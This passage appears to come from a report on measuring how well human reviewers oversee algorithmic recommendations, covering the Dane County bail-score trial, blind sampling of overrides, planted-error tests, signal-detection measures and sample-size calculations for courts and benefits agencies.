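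This works only if the recommendation affects arrestees solely through the judge's decision. If judges told arrestees that the computer had rated them high-risk, and this frightened some into behaving, the calculation would be wrong. A recommendation in one case must also not change how the judge decides the next.

No arrestee has bail set by the AI alone, so its performance is harder to measure. If the AI recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, researchers can see whether the arrestee offended, and so whether the stricter recommendation was necessary. If the judge required cash bail when the AI recommended a signature bond, researchers cannot see whether the arrestee would have offended on a signature bond. They can still calculate a range for the AI's performance by assuming first that all these arrestees would have offended, and then that none would.

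### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial used this design. According to Imai and colleagues, the court numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. The latest published analysis (PNAS, September 2025) covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

In an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases without the printout and 75.5% of the 948 cases with it. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the printout had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

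The increase in agreement did not make decisions more accurate. In the PNAS version, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistaken releases, needless cash bail or the two combined, and their estimates were fairly precise. The best rule they found for when to show the judge the score was to show it only for arrestees with high scores on all three risks, which would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

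The score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge ordered. For new offences, the evidence clearly favoured the judge if needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and it did not favour the score at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The language model Llama 3, given the same inputs as the score, was also harsher than the judge. It is now an old model, and it did not have the police officer's account of the arrest, which the judge had read.

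*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial. The tool noticeably affected some decisions. Among arrestees with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. But across all cases, 28% of arrestees committed a new offence when the tool was available and 27% when it was not. The trial found no significant differences in missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness.

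Griffin and colleagues offer two reasons as their best guesses. First, the score separated risk poorly, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Second, the judge's bail decision seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If that is right, even a perfect score would have prevented little crime in Dane County. A court should measure both how accurate judges' predictions are and whether people's lives improve, because a tool can make predictions more accurate without helping anyone.

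The trial took place in one county, so it cannot show what would happen where judges decide from a written report in five minutes, as in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The results are also weak evidence about better tools, which might help judges more or persuade them more often, because the trial's nine-factor score was poor at separating higher-risk from lower-risk arrestees. The prosecution and defence could see the score whenever the judge could, and some arrestees may have heard about it from their lawyers. That would weaken the assumption that the score affected arrestees only through the judge.

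### Decisions that no outcome can prove right

No later event shows whether a tribunal believed the right witness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that even the standard for a correct decision can be unstable, for instance if the software's provider and the agency using it interpret fairness differently. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

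An agency can get much better evidence from its experts if they do not know what the software recommended. Suppose officials review 20,000 recommended refusals a year and override 880 of them. The agency draws a random sample of 100 overrides and another of 400 accepted recommendations, because a single random sample of 500 cases would contain only about 22 overrides. An experienced colleague decides each case from the file without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision.

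If the colleague agrees with 57 of the 100 overrides and finds that 10 of the 400 approved refusals were wrong, the agency can estimate all three rates:

- Officials corrected about 502 errors (57% of 880) and spoiled about 378 right recommendations.
- They missed about 478 errors (2.5% of the 19,120 refusals they approved).
- The software was therefore wrong in about 980 cases, or 4.9%. Officials corrected 51% of its errors and spoiled 2% of its right answers.

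Review reduced the number of errors from about 980 to 856. The estimate of missed errors is rough because it comes from only ten cases. Officials could have missed between about 260 and 870 of the software's errors, which means they may have caught between 37% and 66% of them.

The colleague can be wrong too, so two colleagues should decide some of the same files separately to show how often they disagree. If they disagree in 8% of cases, a finding that 2.5% of approvals were wrong could be mostly noise. The agency could count a decision as an error only when both colleagues think it was wrong. Where the law leaves the official a real choice, it could count as errors only results that no reasonable official would have reached.

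For repeated tests, a panel can agree on an answer key in advance, much as the three law students did for the Los Angeles debt cases. Panel members should write down their own answers before discussing them, so that the most senior person does not decide every answer. Leaving out cases on which the panel disagrees simplifies scoring, but it also makes the test easier, so reviewers will look better than they are. The panel could keep these cases as a separate set and check whether reviewers recognise them as difficult. The panel should also date the key, because a new appeal ruling can change the right answer.

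According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant. Before the test begins, the panel should therefore choose which definition of fairness the answer key will use.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate, *c*, is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models build and test, recommends tracking this rate over time as a sign of vigilance. It also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. That conclusion is fair only after enough cases. If software is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that 200 cases contain no errors is less than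 2%, so an official who has approved 200 in a row has almost certainly missed something, whereas approving 20 in a row is weak evidence of a missed error.

It is hard to plant errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was too basic to be useful, because AI models found the errors immediately. To make better ones, the testers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. A legal test should also include omissions. A judge can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to know the file to notice that a summary leaves out the defence's medical report.

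The psychology test did not measure false alarms. A test of legal reviewers must include sound recommendations as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The result also depends on where in the process the tester plants the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The same approach would suit a court that uses software to choose which files get a close look. If the software sends 60% of the planted errors for close review and attorneys catch 70% of those, close review catches 42% of all the planted errors. A test that put errors directly into the attorneys' queue would give a catch rate of 70%.

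Planting errors in live cases raises ethical problems. If an official misses a planted error in a real claim, the claimant could lose money, and even an error corrected later may delay the payment. Nobody should plant errors in a bail hearing, where an arrestee's liberty depends on the judge having accurate information. Courts also have reason to keep false documents out of any real file, because parties need to trust the record.

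The safest way to test reviewers is to give them closed cases with the names changed. But reviewers who know they are being tested will probably concentrate harder than usual, so the result shows what they can do at their best. A benefits agency can get closer to ordinary conditions by adding fictional claimants to the daily queue and blocking any letters or payments to them. It should tell staff that such tests happen, though not when, and use the results to improve the review before it considers disciplining anyone. Fictional claims also take time away from real claimants, so the agency should reduce reviewers' quotas to match.

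### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by becoming more skilled or simply by becoming more suspicious. Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in terms of the catch rate *c* and the spoiling rate *b* are:

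sensitivity = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*b*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*b*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers.

| Measure | Cautious reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 70% |
| Right answers spoiled | 2% | 6.3% |
| Sensitivity | 2.05 | 2.05 |
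| Criterion | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Final error rate if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | 4.4% | 7.5% |

The suspicious reviewer catches more of the AI's errors but is no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A manager who looked only at the catch rate might urge every reviewer to be as sceptical, and the agency would then make more mistakes than the AI does alone. If the AI were wrong in 20% of cases, the suspicious reviewer would be the better of the two reviewers.

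According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), overall accuracy could rise because the overseer has become better at telling correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, or because the overseer has become more suspicious of AI recommendations in general. The overall figure can hide which of these happened, and they call for different changes to the design.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence with AI help but without a recommendation. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, so it did not reveal that people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people working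 alone. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at the task, but their standard shifted just as much.

Word puzzles are very different from fraud investigations. But if the same thing happened in fraud investigations, an agency could introduce a recommendation tool, see no change in accuracy, and not notice that its officials had started to accuse more innocent people and miss fewer guilty ones. It should therefore report false accusations and missed fraud separately.

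The best threshold for overriding the AI depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds do equal harm, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − *a*)/*a* times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, where *a* is the AI's error rate. This ratio is 19 for an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases and 49 for one that is wrong in 2%. If missing an error does five times as much harm as overriding a correct recommendation, the 49 falls to about 10. Officials cannot calculate these ratios while reading a file, but an agency can use them to decide whether its reviewers override too rarely or too often.

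Small tests need a correction because a perfect score makes sensitivity infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of planted errors caught and 1 to the total number planted. A reviewer who catches all five planted errors then has a catch rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

### How many errors to plant

A test with 20 planted errors is too small for most purposes. If reviewers catch 12 of them, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

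Suppose an agency wants to know whether its reviewers catch 70% of errors or only 50%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), it needs about 47 planted errors:

*n* = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2]² ≈ 47

Comparing two versions of a review, such as an old screen with which reviewers catch 50% of errors and a new one with which they catch 70%, requires about 93 errors for each version, or 186 in total. Both catch rates are uncertain in this comparison, whereas the first calculation compares one uncertain rate with a fixed standard.

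These numbers apply only if each error is an independent test. If some officials are consistently better than others, each official's results will tend to be similar from one error to the next, and the agency will learn less from each error. With about ten errors per official, even a correlation of 0.1 between one official's results would nearly double the number of errors required for each version, from 93 to about 177. It is therefore better to spread the errors across many officials, so that each receives only a few.

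A test like this is also a poor way to evaluate individuals. If 2% of the cases in the queue are planted errors, an official with 60 cases a day takes about eight weeks to receive 47 of them, while ten officials together receive that many in four days. If a manager ranked staff by how they handled six errors each, the differences would mostly be due to chance.

The spoiling rate, *b*, takes more cases to measure because it is small. An agency needs about 980 sound recommendations to tell a rate of 2% from one of 1%, the break-even point for the more accurate AI in the first example. Examining real overrides usually requires fewer cases. If only 34% of overrides are right, about 70 would be enough to show that most are wrong. If 57% are right, the agency would need about 420 to be confident that review helps, because 57% is close to half.

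### Judging a review that is already running

An agency that already has reviewers can start with the cheapest evidence:

1. Write down which errors count and how much harm each kind does, before looking at any results.
2. Have experienced staff decide a random sample of overrides and approvals blind. At 12 minutes each, 500 cases take 100 hours, compared with 4,000 hours to review 20,000 refusals.
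3. Plant errors in closed or fictional cases to get a better estimate of the catch rate, and mix them with sound recommendations.
4. Hide the recommendation in a random share of real cases for a few months, and have blind reviewers score the decisions that officials make with and without it.
5. Repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model or the agency changes the caseload.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that such testing takes expertise and money, and suggests adding it where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts post, but an agency whose tool recommends refusing people benefits should at least do the blind sample.

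The results point to different remedies.

| Finding | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Most overrides are wrong | Require a second opinion before an override takes effect, or ask reviewers to check only the facts behind the recommendation |
| Most overrides are right, but reviewers miss most planted errors | Give reviewers more time and show them the evidence for each recommendation |
| Reviewers catch errors in tests but rarely in daily work | Look at quotas, fatigue and whether managers discourage overrides |
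| Officials do better without the recommendation | Withdraw it, or show it only in the kinds of case where it helps |
| Review corrects errors for one group of claimants and misses them for another | Fix the software's errors for the second group at the source, and have a second official check those cases until then |
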